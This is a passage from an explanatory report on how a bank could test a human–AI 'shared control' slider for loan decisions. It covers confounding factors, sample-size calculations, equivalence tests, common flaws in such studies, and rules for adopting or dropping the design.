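A test of shared control must therefore keep results, agreement and consistency the same in every arm. Suppose the bank's satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, so a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 4 points. If loans turned out well 10 percentage points more often in one arm, the gap that Musicò and colleagues found would shift that arm's average by 4.25 points (0.10 × 42.5). The bank could mistake this shift for the effect of the slider.

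If every arm uses the same files and software, initial agreement and consistency will be about the same in each. To equalize the results officers see, the bank can tell every officer about ten selected decisions, seven that turned out well and three that turned out badly, and explain that they were selected. Officers in the shared arm can still move the final score closer to their own view, which is part of what the slider offers. If the slider changes how many loans go wrong, satisfaction in daily use will change too, so the bank also needs a later trial with unselected results.

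The bank can measure continued use by letting officers choose an arrangement afterwards and checking their choice again after three months. This works only if officers are free to stop using the software.

### How many people the test needs

The number of people required in each arm is approximately

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

where:

- d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations.
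- z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no difference.
- z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d.

For a difference of 0.2, this gives 2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.04 = 392 people per arm. The table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test* lists 393 for that difference and 64 for a difference of 0.5.

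Four arms of 393 officers require 1,572 in total, more than many banks employ. If each officer works under two arrangements in turn, and the two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 200 officers are enough to compare the arrangements. But officers who have used the working slider may notice that the dummy slider does nothing, so the dummy arm needs separate officers. Giving each officer more files makes that officer's average more precise but isn't a substitute for adding officers.

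Explaining an effect takes far more people than detecting it. If the feeling of influence and real influence each accounted for half of a 0.2 difference, detecting either 0.1 effect would take about 1,570 people per arm. A bank that cannot recruit that many could leave out the dummy arm and the deception it involves.

### When the arms do not differ

Suppose the bank recruits only 64 officers per arm and sees no significant difference. A test of this size misses a true difference of 0.2 about four times in five. The 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of true differences compatible with the data. Even if both arms had the same average, it would run from about −0.35 to 0.35, so the slider might still make officers noticeably more or less satisfied.

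Lakens (2017) warns that researchers often wrongly take a nonsignificant result to mean there is no effect, and recommends an equivalence test instead. The bank first chooses the smallest difference that would matter to it, perhaps by working out what gain would justify the extra time officers spend. If it chooses 0.2, it runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of at least 0.2 and the other to rule out a loss that large. Both tests succeed when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

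Suppose the measured difference is 0.05. With 64 officers per arm, the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.34, so the bank cannot tell whether the difference is large enough to matter. With 429 per arm, it runs from −0.06 to 0.16, and the bank can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. If the true difference is zero, 429 per arm gives the bank an 80 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion.

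### Flaws that recur

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested people without relevant expertise and 7 used a simulated AI system. Other weaknesses are common in research on shared decisions:

| Flaw | Effect on the conclusion | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined scenarios | People report what they expect to like, without bearing the delay or extra work, so their wish for control may look too strong | Use real files and people who do the job |
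| A single session | Novelty may raise satisfaction, and approval has no time to become a reflex | Measure again over several weeks |
| A system that makes no errors | Following it is always right, so blind trust looks like good judgement | Include errors at a realistic rate |
| Arms run at different times | Anything else that changed, such as the software's speed, can create or hide a difference | Run all arms at once |
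| Many outcomes tested | Some differences will appear by chance | Name one main outcome in advance and correct for the rest |

Inviting people to separate phases at random, as Hennekeuser and colleagues did with their travel chatbot, does not fully solve the problem of timing.

### Adopting, revising or dropping the design

Before the test begins, the bank should write down its main outcome, the smallest gain worth having, and how many additional errors it would accept. If satisfaction with the process is the main outcome and 0.2 is the smallest worthwhile gain, the rule could be:

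| Result in the shared arm, compared with full automation | Decision |
|---|---|
| More errors than the limit allows | Revise the slider and test again, however popular it is, and drop it if the second version also fails |
| Errors within the limit, and a significant gain in satisfaction of at least 0.2 | Adopt |
| Any difference in satisfaction is smaller than 0.2, and decisions are clearly better | Adopt for the sake of accuracy |
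| Any difference in satisfaction is smaller than 0.2, and decisions are no better | Drop |
| Officers are significantly less satisfied | Revise if decisions are clearly better, otherwise drop |
| Anything else | Recruit more officers, or leave the current arrangement in place |

The bank should check errors first, or it could adopt a slider that pleases officers but harms applicants. Where the law requires a person with real authority, the bank cannot replace the slider with full automation, so it has to look for another shared design. Even if officers like the dummy slider as much as the working one, the bank should not install it, because they would be answering for decisions they could not change.

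The bank should start with a few branches, using planted errors and the three-statement trust questionnaire every week. It also needs to repeat the test when it replaces the software. Everett and colleagues suggest that findings about trust in AI may go out of date, and officers who learned when to doubt the old score may not know where the new one goes wrong.
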